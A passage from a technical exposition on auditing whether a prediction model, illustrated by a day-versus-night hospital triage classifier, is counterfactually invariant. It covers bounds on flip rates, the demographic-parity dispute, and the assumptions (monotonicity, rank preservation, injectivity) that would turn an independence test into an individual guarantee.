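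The auditor should report how many cases the comparison leaves out on each shift. Here the auditor would write, "The result covers 60% of patients, including all day-shift patients but only 43% of night-shift patients." Without those figures, a reader might assume the result applies to the patients for whom a missed urgent mark is most dangerous.

### Bounding the rest

Trimming changes the question the hospital asked. Susmann and colleagues object to this and propose keeping the original question and reporting a range as the answer. They estimate the outcomes that the data can support and set the missing ones to their lowest and highest possible values. If the violations are structural and the outcome lies between 0 and 1, the width of the range equals the share of cases with no chance of receiving one of the treatments.

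In the triage example, that share is 40%. The rates are equal among mild patients, but over all patients, moving everyone from day to night could change the share marked urgent by anywhere from −12 to +28 percentage points. This range includes zero, so the data are compatible with marginal invariance, but also with a large effect.

A range can still show the direction of an effect if few cases lack overlap or the effect is large. If 40% of patients are severe and their urgent rate at night is the same 70%, the rate among mild patients would need to be more than 20 points higher at night than by day for the range to exclude zero. A much smaller gap among mild patients would already refute conditional invariance, so the range is useful mainly for assessing the overall workload and how much uncertainty remains after a pass.

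Susmann and colleagues also treat patients with very small probabilities as if they had no overlap, which widens the range but removes the patients who make the estimate unstable. They applied the method to 5,735 hospital patients, 2,184 of whom had a catheter inserted into the right side of the heart within 24 hours of admission. Adjusting for 72 variables, a standard 95% confidence interval for the effect on 30-day survival covered every possible value, from −100 to +100 percentage points. Their method gave −10 to −3, because only a very small group had extreme probabilities. The bounds still depend on ignorability, so they don't account for hidden causes.

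Additional assumptions can narrow the range. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) limits how fast the average outcome can change as patients' characteristics change. Suppose severity runs from 1 to 5, the day shift has only patients at levels 1 to 3, and the model marks 50% of the day shift's level 3 patients urgent. If the day rate can change by at most 10 percentage points per level, it must lie between 40% and 60% at level 4 and between 30% and 70% at level 5. The auditor then has to state this assumption in the conclusion. The auditor cannot use the file to check it at levels 4 and 5, and a model that reacts to a phrase doctors use only for the sickest patients could violate it.

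## Why equal distributions do not show unchanged individual predictions

Suppose that at the triage hospital, ignorability holds given severity, both shifts see patients of each severity, the file is so large that chance plays no part, and the model's urgent rates are exactly equal on the two shifts. The hospital then knows that moving everyone to the other shift would leave those rates unchanged. It does not know how many patients would keep the same mark, because patients who gain an urgent mark could offset those who lose one.

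### Four types of patient

Since each patient has one potential mark per shift, a patient is always marked urgent, never marked urgent, marked urgent only at night, or marked urgent only by day. Fawkes and Evans use these four response types to find every causal model that fits a given set of data. Their example has a binary context, a binary outcome and no variable that affects both, so in the hospital it corresponds to patients who all have the same severity.

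Let r be the share of patients who are urgent only at night. If the urgent rates on the two shifts are equal, the share who are urgent only by day must also be r, because always-urgent patients add the same amount to both rates. If the rate is 50%, always-urgent and never-urgent patients each make up 50% − r of the total. Then r can be anything from 0 to 50%, so the flip rate, 2r, can be anything from 0 to 100%.

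| Always urgent | Never urgent | Urgent only at night | Urgent only by day | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The models in all three rows produce the same file. The first is invariant. In the second, a patient's day mark does not predict the night mark. The third is the exclusive-or model, which reverses every mark. Infinitely many other models also fit the file, and Fawkes and Evans point out that only the first of all these models is invariant.

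The same reasoning works when the rates differ. The night rate minus the day rate is the share urgent only at night minus the share urgent only by day. The flip rate is the sum of those two shares. The file gives only the difference, and so would a randomised trial.

The same problem arises with richer outputs. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), a paper on models that predict the effects of actions, proves that no criterion based only on the distribution of outcomes under each action can reveal what a different action would have done to the same case. In its example, the outcomes are points in a plane with a round, bell-shaped distribution. If changing the action rotates every point about the centre, the distribution stays the same even though almost every point moves.

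### Independences set no limit on the flip rate

No set of independences implies any bound on P(Ŷ(c) = Ŷ(c′)), the share of cases whose prediction stays the same, even when the prediction is binary (Fawkes and Evans, Proposition 4.4). An auditor therefore cannot narrow the range by checking more independences, such as independence between mark and shift given age, or given the presenting complaint.

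The proof uses the example with a 50% rate. If every other variable in the file is independent random noise, then all the recorded variables are independent of each other, and the data pass every independence test. The flip rate can still be anything from 0 to 100%.

Proposition 4.5 gives the same result for a function of the input, such as a trained model, as long as it does not give every input the same output. So knowing that the mark comes from a fixed function of the note does not help the hospital. If the night notes had exactly the same distribution of wordings as the day notes, no classifier could tell the shifts apart, and every model that reads only the notes would pass. But a patient's night note could still differ from the same patient's day note, and the model could mark the two differently.

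### What the recorded rates add

Independence says only that two rates are equal, whereas the file also shows what they are. This matters because a model that marks 1% of patients urgent on either shift cannot change the marks of half of them. The response types lead to a general limit, which goes beyond what Fawkes and Evans prove about independences. Suppose that at severity s the model marks a share q of patients urgent on both shifts. The derivation takes three steps:

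1. The patients whose marks would change are those urgent only at night, a share r, and those urgent only by day, also a share r.
2. Everyone who is urgent only at night is among the patients urgent at night, so r ≤ q.
3. Everyone who is urgent only at night is also among the patients not urgent by day, so r ≤ 1 − q.

The flip rate at severity s is therefore at most

2 · min(q, 1 − q).

Some model reaches this limit for every q, so the limit cannot be lowered without further assumptions. The earlier triage table, in which the model passed perfectly, gives these figures:

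| Severity | Share of patients | Urgent on either shift | Highest possible flip rate | Flip rate if the two marks are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| High | 40% | 70% | 60% | 42% |
| All | 100% | 40% | 48% | 36% |

A model could therefore pass the test perfectly even if its marks for 960 of the 2,000 patients would change with the shift. That many changes would require the shift to reverse marks systematically, so that no mild patient was marked urgent on both shifts. In the less contrived case in the last column, a patient's two marks are no more alike than those of two randomly chosen patients of the same severity. Each mark then changes with probability 2q(1 − q), which averages 36% across all patients. A model could behave this way if it relied on incidental wording that varies between doctors.

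Accounting for severity narrows the range. An auditor who knew only the adjusted rate of 40% on both shifts would get a limit of 80% instead of 48%. Splitting patients more finely, say by age and complaint, can lower the limit further and never raises it, provided that ignorability and positivity still hold. The limit is zero only if every group's urgent rate is 0% or 100%, which means that S determines the mark. The hospital could then read the mark off the nurse's grade and would not need a model. A useful model distinguishes between patients with the same S, so flips remain possible.

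This bound on flips follows from applying a result in Tian and Pearl's *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) in both directions. They show that, without confounding, the share of cases that would be positive in one context and negative in the other is at most the smaller of the positive rate in the first context and the negative rate in the second, and that no better limit is possible from the same information. Kuroki's *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (2012) uses covariates to derive narrower bounds.

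*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) comes closest to the bound for a whole population. In its main example, a website tests a new design and finds that the click rate is 50% with both the old and the new version. The change might affect nobody, or it might make half the users start clicking and the other half stop. Kallus bounds the share who stop clicking by applying the limit within each group of similar users and averaging the results. For the triage model, this means that at most 24% of patients would lose an urgent mark by moving from night to day. When the rates are equal, as many patients gain a mark as lose one, so the mark would change for at most 48%. Kallus also proves that data can determine the exact share harmed by a change only if, in almost every group, everyone has the same outcome under at least one of the two options.

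The flip rate can also understate how much urgent marks depend on the shift, because most patients may not be marked urgent on either shift. Tian and Pearl also bound the share of urgent night marks that would not have been urgent by day. Here that share is at most 30%/70%, or 43%, for severe patients and can be 100% for mild ones. The file contains 500 urgent night notes, 420 on severe patients and 80 on mild ones, so up to 260 of those marks could have depended on the patient arriving at night.

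Causal knowledge can tighten these bounds. Tian and Pearl show that the flip rate equals the gap in rates if changing the context can move predictions in only one direction. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the bounds using partial knowledge of the causal graph. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) estimates similar bounds for fairness measures that data and causal knowledge cannot determine exactly, and applies them to COMPAS, a dataset of scores for defendants' risk of reoffending.

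### A failed test can go with fewer flips

The bounds also show that a model that fails the test can change fewer marks than one that passes. If the day and night rates at some severity are q₁ and q₂, the flip rate at that severity lies between |q₁ − q₂| and the smaller of q₁ + q₂ and 2 − q₁ − q₂. In the earlier example where effects cancelled across severities, the model failed the test. Its flip rate could be at most 50% for mild patients and 75% for severe ones, so overall it may change anywhere from 12% to 60% of marks. The model that passed may change anywhere from 0% to 48%.

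Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, measured both flips and gaps in classifiers that recognised smiling or blond hair in face photographs. They measured flips by changing the apparent sex of the person in each photograph with an image-editing model, asking annotators to discard bad edits, and counting how often a classifier changed its answer. They measured gaps on the unedited test photographs, as the largest difference in rates between men and women with the same true label.

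| Classifier | Answers changed by the edit | Largest gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling, ordinary training | 18.1% | 7.7 points |
| Blond hair, ordinary training | 10.3% | 47.1 points |
| Blond hair, trained to agree on edited pairs | 2.5% | 51.0 points |

The smiling classifier changed more than twice as many answers as its largest gap would suggest, which can happen when changes in opposite directions offset each other. Some of the changes may come from the editing, because a second group of annotators found that about 6% of the features meant to stay the same, including smiling itself, had changed. Only 144 edited photographs remained after selection for this task.

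The last row shows few flips and a very large gap, which would be impossible if ignorability held given the label. Jung and colleagues attribute this to features such as hair length, which is correlated with beards and other sex characteristics but not caused by them. Adding a beard doesn't change hair length, so the predictions of a classifier that relies on hair length will differ between men and women as groups but stay the same after the edit.

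### The dispute over demographic parity

Fairness researchers have argued about whether equal distributions are enough to show counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) claim in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two criteria are nearly the same. Without confounding, the conditional-independence test has nothing to adjust for, so it simply tests for demographic parity. If they were right, passing that test would come close to proving counterfactual fairness.

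Counterfactual fairness implies parity when there is no confounding, and this half of the claim is undisputed. An appendix to *Counterfactual Fairness* had already derived parity for predictors whose background variables can be worked out from the attribute and the features.

The disputed half is a theorem that every predictor with parity can become a counterfactually fair one. The proof treats the prediction itself as a background trait u and defines a new predictor that outputs u. Parity makes u independent of the attribute, as a background trait should be. In the resulting causal model, changing the attribute does not change u, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

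Applied to the exclusive-or triage model, this construction treats each patient's mark as something the patient had before arriving. Moving a patient to the other shift therefore leaves the mark unchanged in the constructed model, but reverses it in the actual hospital. The "new" predictor gives every patient the same mark as the old one, and only the explanation of where the mark comes from has changed.

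Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that parity need not imply counterfactual fairness once someone has specified a causal model, but they say they consider a different setting, in which they can build a model of their choice. An auditor can't choose the model, because the audit is about what would happen in this particular hospital. Silva similarly objects that, in their proof, Rosenblatt and Witter confuse a mathematical construct with a latent variable that has a causal meaning.

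Silva also gives a counterexample with numerical scores. Suppose the triage model scores each note by its length compared with other notes from the same shift, subtracting the shift's average length and dividing by its standard deviation:

Ŷ = (X − μ_C) / σ_C.

If note lengths follow a normal distribution on each shift, the scores have the same standard normal distribution on both, so the model satisfies parity. How much an individual patient's score differs between shifts depends on ρ, the correlation between the lengths of patients' day and night notes. If ρ = 1, every patient gets the same score on both shifts. If ρ = 0.5, a patient who scored 2 by day would score 1 at night on average, with a standard deviation of 0.87.

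No file or randomised trial contains both notes for the same patient, so neither can reveal ρ. Suppose the model marks every above-average score urgent. The flip rate is then arccos(ρ)/π, which is 0 for ρ = 1, 1/3 for ρ = 0.5, 1/2 for ρ = 0 and 1 for ρ = −1. This is the same range as in the table of response types, but here it comes from a model that someone might plausibly build.

The equation X = C + ε assumes that a patient has one noise term ε, which is the same in every context. Silva compares this with X = C + ε_C, where each context has its own noise term but all the terms have the same distribution. No experiment can distinguish the two equations, yet a predictor that outputs X − C is counterfactually fair under the first and not under the second. Silva concludes that parity implies counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions.

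Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of counterfactual fairness. In another of Rosenblatt and Witter's examples, a predictor depends on height and hidden charm. It predicts success for charming people if they are short and for uncharming people if they are tall. This is the exclusive-or model again, so changing someone's height always reverses the prediction. Rosenblatt and Witter still count the predictor as counterfactually fair because they compare probabilities, not the two predictions for one person. Each person is equally likely to be charming or not, so the probability of predicted success is 50% at either height.

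*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) explicitly draws fresh noise for the counterfactual, because it treats noise as outside disturbances, such as a noisy neighbour who keeps a student from finishing homework. It proves that, under this definition, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity given a latent variable that describes the person's situation. In the hospital, fresh noise would mean asking what a night doctor might write about a similar patient. That is a reasonable question for someone who sets emergency department policy, but the answer does not show whether the model would have marked a particular patient who waited four hours as urgent on the other shift.

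Rosenblatt and Witter's own experiment shows that parity determines little about individual predictions. On law school data, one of the original methods for counterfactual fairness and a simple rescaling of scores within each group both achieved parity, but they ranked the same 40 Black men in very different orders. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still treats the claimed equivalence between counterfactual fairness and parity as established, and rejects counterfactual fairness partly for that reason.

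### How rare invariant models are

The second part of Fawkes and Evans's Proposition 4.4 makes the more pessimistic claim that, among discrete causal models that satisfy the independences implied by invariance, the invariant ones have measure zero. Measure generalises length, area and volume, so the invariant models take up none of the space of such models.

The shares of the four response types add up to 100%, so three numbers describe a model, and all possible models fill a solid. Models that pass the test have equal shares of the two changing types, so they lie on a flat slice through the solid. Invariant models have no changing patients, so they lie along one edge of the slice, and an edge has no area. The general proof uses the fact that the independences are polynomial equations in the model's probabilities and the flip rate is also a polynomial in them. A polynomial that is not zero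 everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero, and the example with a 50% flip rate shows that the flip rate is not zero everywhere.

A model that passes may still be invariant, because a set with measure zero need not have probability zero. Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, illustrates this with a dartboard. A thin line on the board has no area, but the chance of hitting it depends on how the player throws. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, gives the example of the rational numbers, which have measure zero among the real numbers. People still use them all the time because they don't pick numbers at random from the number line.

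Both discuss the measure-zero argument for faithfulness, the assumption that effects do not cancel exactly. In the hospital example, that argument would lead to the opposite conclusion from Proposition 4.4. The slice of passing models has no volume within the solid, so a model that responds to the shift would pass only if its effects cancelled exactly, and the better explanation of a pass is that the shift has no effect. Choosing between the two arguments requires knowing something about how the models came about as well as their measure.

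Suppose that 20 of 100 candidate models are invariant by design, because their developers let them use only facts that the shift cannot affect. Of the other 80, suppose 10% have a gap too small for the hospital to detect. Then 28 models pass, and 20 of them, or 71%, are invariant. If developers instead train the other 80 with a penalty until they pass, all 100 models pass and only 20% are exactly invariant, although the penalty may also reduce the number of flips, as it did in the 2021 text experiments.

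Some models respond to the shift but pass the test for a reason other than training or coincidence. If the same doctors work both shifts, moving a patient to the other shift usually means that a different doctor writes the note. A model that reacts to a doctor's habits, such as writing "pt" for "patient", would then change some marks in each direction, and equally often in each because the shifts draw on the same staff. Andersen gives a biological example. Sea slugs in estuaries have mechanisms that keep their internal salt level steady as the saltiness of the water changes, because slugs without them would have died. The two salt levels are therefore independent over a wide range, even though the water affects the slug in several ways.

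Also, only exactly invariant models have measure zero. Models near the edge of the slice cover a positive area, and a hospital would probably be satisfied with a flip rate of 1%. If every point on the slice were equally likely, 10% of passing models would have a flip rate of 5% or less, 19% would have a flip rate of 10% or less, and the average flip rate would be a third. We have no reason to think real models are spread evenly, but the calculation shows that approximate invariance is not vanishingly rare, even in models not designed for it.

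Assuming faithfulness rules out effects that cancel exactly, but with finite data, effects that nearly cancel can mislead an analyst just as badly. In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) calculated how much of the space of linear Gaussian models is nearly unfaithful in this way. They counted a model as nearly unfaithful if some correlation that the graph allows is below 0.01, and found that the share of such models can be "surprisingly large" even for ten variables with two neighbours each on average. When a model passes, an auditor therefore cannot dismiss near-cancellation as very unlikely.

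It is harder to design a predictor that avoids Proposition 4.6, the earlier result that invariant functions in almost all discrete causal models use nothing downstream of the context. Fawkes and Evans prove this by fixing a function that uses some downstream variable and constructing one causal model in which it is not invariant. By the polynomial argument, the function can then be invariant only on a set of models of measure zero. There are finitely many functions of discrete variables, so the union of these sets also has measure zero. The result therefore covers any function a developer chooses, even after studying the hospital, because the developer does not control how the doctors write.

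In almost all models of notes, any two notes have some chance of being the day and night notes of the same patient. So if the predictor marks any two notes differently, the flip rate is above zero. The rate could be one in a billion or one in two, and the proposition does not show which. The exceptions are models in which certain pairs can never occur, such as the earlier example where a night template always adds exactly two words. Software can enforce such a rule, but the rule no longer holds if even one doctor deletes a word from the template.

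## Extra assumptions that turn the test into a guarantee for individual cases

A pass can rule out flips if the hospital also knows how each patient's day mark relates to their night mark. The hospital cannot learn this relation from the file, so it has to argue for it from how the doctors write and how the model works.

### Changes in one direction only

The simplest such assumption is monotonicity, which means that changing the context can move the prediction in one direction only. Suppose that moving a patient from day to night can add an urgent mark but never remove one. With urgent coded as 1, at any severity s:

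1. P(Ŷ(night) ≠ Ŷ(day) | S = s) = P(Ŷ(night) = 1, Ŷ(day) = 0 | S = s), because nobody is urgent only by day.
2. P(Ŷ(night) = 1, Ŷ(day) = 0 | S = s) = P(Ŷ(night) = 1 | S = s) − P(Ŷ(day) = 1 | S = s), because everyone urgent by day is also urgent at night.

If the model passes the test, and ignorability and positivity hold, then the difference in the second line and the flip rate are both zero.

The direction can vary between severities, and the auditor does not need to know it. In the earlier example with cancelling effects, moving to the night shift raises the urgent rate among mild patients and lowers it among severe ones. If all changes within each severity go in the same direction, exactly 12% of marks depend on the shift, the lowest figure the recorded rates allow. An auditor who compares only the overall adjusted rates, which are equal in this example, needs the stronger assumption that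 the direction is the same at every severity.

Whether monotonicity is plausible depends on both the model and the notes. Suppose the model adds up points for alarming words such as "confused" and marks a note urgent above some total. Suppose also that tired night doctors leave out some of these words but never add any. Then no patient's night note can score higher than the same patient's day note. An auditor can check the assumption about the model by confirming that no word has negative points. This is much harder with a neural network, because the effect of a word can depend on the words around it. The assumption about the doctors is even harder to defend, because it fails if even one night doctor includes an alarming word that the day doctor would have left out.

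The guarantee still holds approximately if only a few patients violate the assumption. If a share d of patients move against the assumed direction, the flip rate equals the gap in rates plus 2d. So an auditor who finds equal rates and is confident that at most 2% of patients move the wrong way can conclude that at most 4% of marks depend on the shift. In the exclusive-or model, d is 50%, so the flip rate is 100%.

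The data can disprove a claimed direction but cannot confirm it. If the hospital says that the night shift only removes urgent marks, and ignorability holds, then a higher urgent rate at night at even one severity level contradicts the claim. Equal rates are consistent with either direction and with a mixture of the two.

### Cases that keep their rank

Some models give a numerical score instead of a yes-or-no mark. The corresponding assumption is rank preservation: among patients of the same severity, whoever has the tenth-highest score by day would also have the tenth-highest at night. Let F_c(y) be the share of patients at severity s who would score y or less on shift c, and suppose that there are no ties. Rank preservation means that, with probability one,

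F_day(Ŷ(day)) = F_night(Ŷ(night)).

If the model passes the test, F_day and F_night are the same function. Each patient's two scores then have the same rank in the same distribution, so the scores are equal.

Applying a threshold to such a score gives a monotone mark. On each shift, the urgent patients are those above a certain rank, so the urgent patients on one shift include all those on the other. The earlier model that scored notes by their relative length preserves ranks if the correlation ρ between a patient's day and night note lengths is 1, but not if it is 0.5.

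Rank preservation is plausible when patients of equal severity differ in only one factor that affects the score, and the score rises with that factor on both shifts. For example, a night template that shortens every note by a fifth keeps the notes in order of length. But free text usually depends on many factors, including the symptoms, the patient's history and the doctor's habits. If a different doctor writes the night note, a patient with an unusually long day note might have had an unusually short one at night.

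### Recovering the noise from the record

Quinzan and colleagues, whose paper appeared in its final form in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in July 2024, take a different approach. They assume that the recorded variables reveal everything relevant that nobody recorded. Let W be a set of recorded variables, which may include the context. A predictor is invariant to C with respect to W if, for all contexts c and c′ and all values w,

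P(Ŷ(c) = y | W = w) = P(Ŷ(c′) = y | W = w).

The strength of this definition depends on W. If W includes the shift and the note, which together determine the mark the patient received, the definition rules out every flip.

Their theorem gives a condition on the recorded data that is sufficient for this kind of invariance. It makes three assumptions:

- S is a valid adjustment set for C and W together, so it would support setting the note as well as the shift.
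- Every variable in W, apart from the context, has all its direct causes in C or W.
- The equation for each of these variables is injective in its noise. With the direct causes held fixed, different values of the noise always produce different values of the variable.

If these hold and

Ŷ ⊥ (C, W) | S,

then the predictor is invariant to C with respect to W. The auditor has to know the causal graph but not the equations.

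Injectivity makes it possible to work backwards from a variable to its noise. In the first of Silva's two equations, X = C + ε, subtracting C from X recovers ε. In the second, X = C + ε_C, a patient's record reveals the noise for only one context. No experiment can tell the two equations apart, so none can confirm injectivity. For the triage notes, injectivity fails if two patients of equal severity would both have the day note "chest pain" but only one would have a night note that adds "sweating", because the day note does not show which of the two patients it describes.

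The assumption is very strong for a yes-or-no variable. Suppose W contains a variable recording whether the note mentions pain. With shift and severity fixed, this variable has only two possible values, so by injectivity its noise can take at most two values, and on each shift those two noise values must produce opposite values of the variable. At any given severity, changing the shift therefore changes the variable either for no patient or for every patient. This rules out a night shift on which only some doctors forget to mention pain.

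### From independence to invariance

The proof by Quinzan and colleagues is easiest to follow with one patient as an example, who has severity s, came at night and has the note x. Here W contains the shift, the severity and the note.

1. The shift, severity and note determine the patient's noise N_X, by injectivity.
2. They therefore also determine the note this patient would have had by day, x′ = h(day, s, N_X). If W contains several variables that the context affects, the proof works through them in causal order.
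3. Setting the shift to day has the same effect on the prediction as setting the shift to day and the note to x′, because the note would have become x′ anyway.
4. Since S is a valid adjustment set for shift and note together, the distribution of the resulting prediction is P(Ŷ = y | C = day, X = x′, S = s), which involves only recorded variables.
5. By the assumed independence, this equals P(Ŷ = y | S = s).

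The final expression contains neither the shift nor the note. Repeating the argument with the shift set to night gives the same expression, so the two distributions are equal. If W leaves out severity, the proof averages the expression in step 4 over the severities of patients with that shift and note. The theorem does not list positivity, but step 4 also requires it, because the conditional probability is defined only if such day cases occur.

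### What the condition leaves the model to use

This theorem requires a much stronger independence than the one in the ordinary test. The prediction must be independent of the note as well as the shift, even though the model computes the prediction from the note. A deterministic model can meet this requirement only if its prediction is a function of S.

To see why, fix a severity s. The mark is f(X), and the condition makes it independent of X among patients of that severity. It is then independent of anything computed from X, including f(X), which is the mark itself. For any mark y, the event Ŷ = y is therefore independent of itself:

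P(Ŷ = y | S = s) = P(Ŷ = y and Ŷ = y | S = s) = P(Ŷ = y | S = s)².

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so every patient of severity s gets the same mark. For a numerical score, the same argument applies to the event Ŷ ≤ t for every threshold t. The argument also applies whenever S and W together determine the prediction. This result is derived here from the theorem's condition. Quinzan and colleagues do not present it with the theorem, and a search found no published statement of it.

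If S takes only the values low and high severity, only four triage models satisfy the condition: those that mark everyone urgent, nobody, only the severe patients, or only the mild ones. The earlier model, which marks 20% of mild and 70% of severe patients urgent, fails the condition whether or not it is invariant. For example, if it relies on symptoms that doctors on both shifts always record in the same words, its flip rate is zero, but it still fails because its marks depend on the note and not on severity alone.

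The injectivity assumption is also unnecessary in this example. The nurse grades severity before the shift can affect anything, so a model that uses only severity gives each patient the same mark on either shift, whatever the equation for the note is.

Leaving the note out of W avoids this restriction but weakens the guarantee. If W contains only the shift, the theorem no longer needs injectivity, and the condition becomes the ordinary test. The exclusive-or model passes that test and still reverses every mark. It would fail the condition if W also included the record number, because shift and record number together determine its marks. But if W determines the marks of every model the hospital might use, the restriction to functions of S returns.

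### Predictors built from unaffected variables

A developer who can accept that restriction can more directly build a predictor that uses only variables the context does not affect. *Counterfactual Fairness* established that such a predictor is invariant by construction, and calls this approach Level 1. It requires correct knowledge of which variables the context can affect, but no independence test, ignorability or positivity. The functions of S are exactly the Level 1 predictors if S contains all the recorded variables that the context does not affect, and a smaller class if S contains only some of them.

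Level 1 discards information. *Counterfactually Fair Representation* (2023) points out that the context may affect all or most of the features, leaving little to predict from. In the hospital example, Level 1 excludes the whole note, but the model could still use the severity grade, the patient's age and whether the patient came by ambulance.

Level 1 allows variables that influence the context. A triage model could use whether a patient has a daytime job, which affects when the patient comes in, and still be invariant to the shift. Kusner and colleagues object to this in fairness applications, arguing that if race is protected and a mother's race affects her child's race, the mother's race should be protected too. Silva also expects protected attributes to typically include their causes, but says that counterfactual fairness does not require this, because what to protect is a value judgement.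 The hospital likewise has to decide whether it objects to a model that uses patients' jobs.

According to *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), a counterfactually fair prediction may use a feature that the attribute affects, but only through that feature's noise term. A developer who can recover the noise can therefore use information from such features. Suppose notes on severe patients average 120 words by day and 80 at night, and each patient's note differs from the shift's average by the same number of words on both shifts. A patient with a 100-word night note is 20 words above average and would have had a 140-word note by day. A model that uses only this 20-word difference is invariant. A model that averages the patient's two potential lengths, here 100 and 140, is also invariant if it does so regardless of the patient's actual shift. Silva gives a predictor of this second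 kind, a weighted sum of the feature's potential values.

Both models pass the ordinary test given severity, but they fail the condition Ŷ ⊥ (C, W) | S when W includes the note, because they use information from the note. The theorem's condition therefore excludes many useful invariant predictors when the noise is recoverable. Building these predictors requires the equation for the note, and a wrong equation can make them no longer invariant. For example, if differences from the average are twice as large by day, a patient whose note is 20 words above average at night would have one 40 words above average by day. A model that marks notes urgent when they exceed the average by 30 words would mark this patient's note urgent by day but not at night.

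### Measuring invariance in experiments

In practice, Quinzan and colleagues train a neural network to minimise its prediction error plus a penalty weighted by γ, rather than requiring exact independence. The penalty is a kernel statistic that measures how strongly the predictions depend on C and W given S, and it is zero only under conditional independence. A larger γ gives a more invariant but usually less accurate model.

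To measure invariance, they use the variance of counterfactual predictions, or VCF:

VCF(Ŷ) = E_w [ Var_c ( E[Ŷ(c) | W = w] ) ].

The simulations take 1,000 observed cases, compute what the predictor would have predicted for each under 500 randomly drawn contexts, and calculate the variance of those predictions for each case. The VCF is the average of these variances. Calculating it requires the true causal model, so it is possible only with simulated or partly simulated data.

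The VCF depends on W, as the definition of invariance does. In the exclusive-or example with half the patients on each shift, if W contains only shift and severity, the average potential mark is 0.5 on either shift and the VCF is zero. If W also contains the record number, each patient's potential marks are 1 on one shift and 0 on the other, and the VCF is 0.25. More generally, when W determines both potential marks and the shifts are equally common, the VCF of a yes-or-no mark is a quarter of the flip rate.

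For each setting, Quinzan and colleagues generated 10,000 synthetic cases with a context, variables that it affects, and common causes of the context and the outcome. They trained on 80% of the cases and tested on the rest. As γ rose from 0.01 to 100, the VCF fell and the mean squared error rose, and the penalty closely tracked the VCF. The penalty also reduced the VCF when the context consisted of 10 or 50 variables instead of one.

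They then compared the penalised model with Level 1, Level 2 and a naive predictor on data where the noise does not simply add to the other causes. Level 2 also uses what remains of the affected variables after a regression on the context, as in the example with note lengths. The naive predictor only leaves the context out of its inputs. For some values of γ, the penalised model had a lower error and a lower VCF than Level 2 and the naive predictor. Level 1 had a VCF of exactly zero but a higher error than the penalised model had when its VCF was close to zero.

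This last result is consistent with the derivation above, because a model with a small but non-zero penalty can still use a little information from the affected variables. If the penalty were exactly zero, the model could use only S, so it could not be more accurate than the best Level 1 predictor.

The dSprites dataset contains black-and-white images of shapes that vary in size, orientation and position. Quinzan and colleagues constructed an outcome from these properties and some added ones, such as colour, and treated horizontal position as the context. The penalty discouraged dependence on horizontal position, scale, colour and orientation given shape and vertical position. Over eight runs with γ up to 500, the VCF fell almost to zero while the mean squared error rose, within a range of roughly 0.6 to 1.2. Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable because a fully independent model could use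 only shape and vertical position.

The last experiment used the Adult census data to predict whether someone's income exceeds a threshold. The context variables were gender and age, which affect marital status, education, occupation, working hours and work class. The true causal model is unknown, so the researchers fitted one, using neural networks to infer the unobserved variables, and computed the VCF from it. The VCF therefore measures invariance in the fitted model, which may be wrong about the actual people.

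The methods' accuracies ranged from roughly 70% to 82%. As γ increased, the penalised model's accuracy fell at first and then stayed constant. When its VCF was close to zero, it was about as accurate as Level 1. It was more accurate than a path-specific method, which also has zero VCF by design, and it was more accurate and had a lower VCF than Level 2. The naive predictor was more accurate than the penalised model for γ of 5 or more, but the penalised model could reach a lower VCF.

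The match with Level 1 is expected from the derivation. In the graph for these data, gender and age do not affect the remaining attributes. If the penalty holds those attributes fixed, as the image experiment holds shape and vertical position fixed, then a model with zero penalty can use only those attributes, which are the ones Level 1 uses. A developer who wants zero VCF could therefore train a Level 1 predictor directly. This would also save computation, because training with the penalty can take from two to several hundred times as long. The penalised method is more useful to someone willing to accept some variation in return for accuracy.

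Quinzan and colleagues report that forcing the penalty to zero typically makes predictions too inaccurate to be useful, especially with little data. They suggest first deciding how much accuracy to give up, for example 5%, and then choosing the largest γ that stays within this limit. The theorem requires a penalty of exactly zero, so it does not apply to such a model. Under the theorem's other assumptions, the counterfactual distributions converge as the penalty approaches zero, but this does not give the auditor a limit on the flip rate for any particular penalty.

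The flip-rate bound from the ordinary test can provide a guarantee for individual cases. Suppose a penalised triage model marks 2% of mild patients and 98% of severe patients urgent on both shifts. If ignorability holds, at most 4% of its marks depend on the shift, whether or not injectivity holds. The bound is this low because the model's marks almost always match the severity grade.

### Whether a guarantee needs assumptions this strong

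In an October 2023 version of their paper, Quinzan and colleagues called injectivity strong and untestable, but said that any method claiming to guarantee counterfactual invariance from observational data provably needs assumptions that are at least comparably strong. In the published version, they claim only that additional assumptions are always required. They also note that many commonly used models satisfy injectivity, including all those with additive noise.

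The modest claim is right, since Fawkes and Evans showed that no set of independences limits the flip rate. But the extra assumption need not be as strong as injectivity. For a yes-or-no mark, monotonicity is enough to guarantee that a model that passes the ordinary test has a flip rate of zero, and the model can still use the note. Monotonicity is also untestable, but a hospital may find it easier to defend a claim about the direction of an effect than a claim that each note contains everything relevant about the patient and the doctor.

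Quinzan and colleagues acknowledge that they found it hard to give convincing examples where their assumptions hold, because someone can often think of a hidden common cause that the graph omits. They rely instead on experiments in which their method worked even though the data violated some of the assumptions. In one experiment, it did about as well as Veitch and colleagues' 2021 method on the two causal graphs that method was designed for, even with confounding that the theorem excludes.

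The derivation suggests why the method can work without injectivity. The penalty pushes the model towards using only S, and if the context does not affect S, such a model is invariant whatever the noise. The guarantee then depends on S being unaffected. If tired night nurses grade more patients as severe, a model that marks patients urgent exactly when they are graded severe still satisfies Ŷ ⊥ (C, W) | S, even though it would have marked some of them differently by day.

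## Direct influence and hidden causes in the Berkeley admissions data

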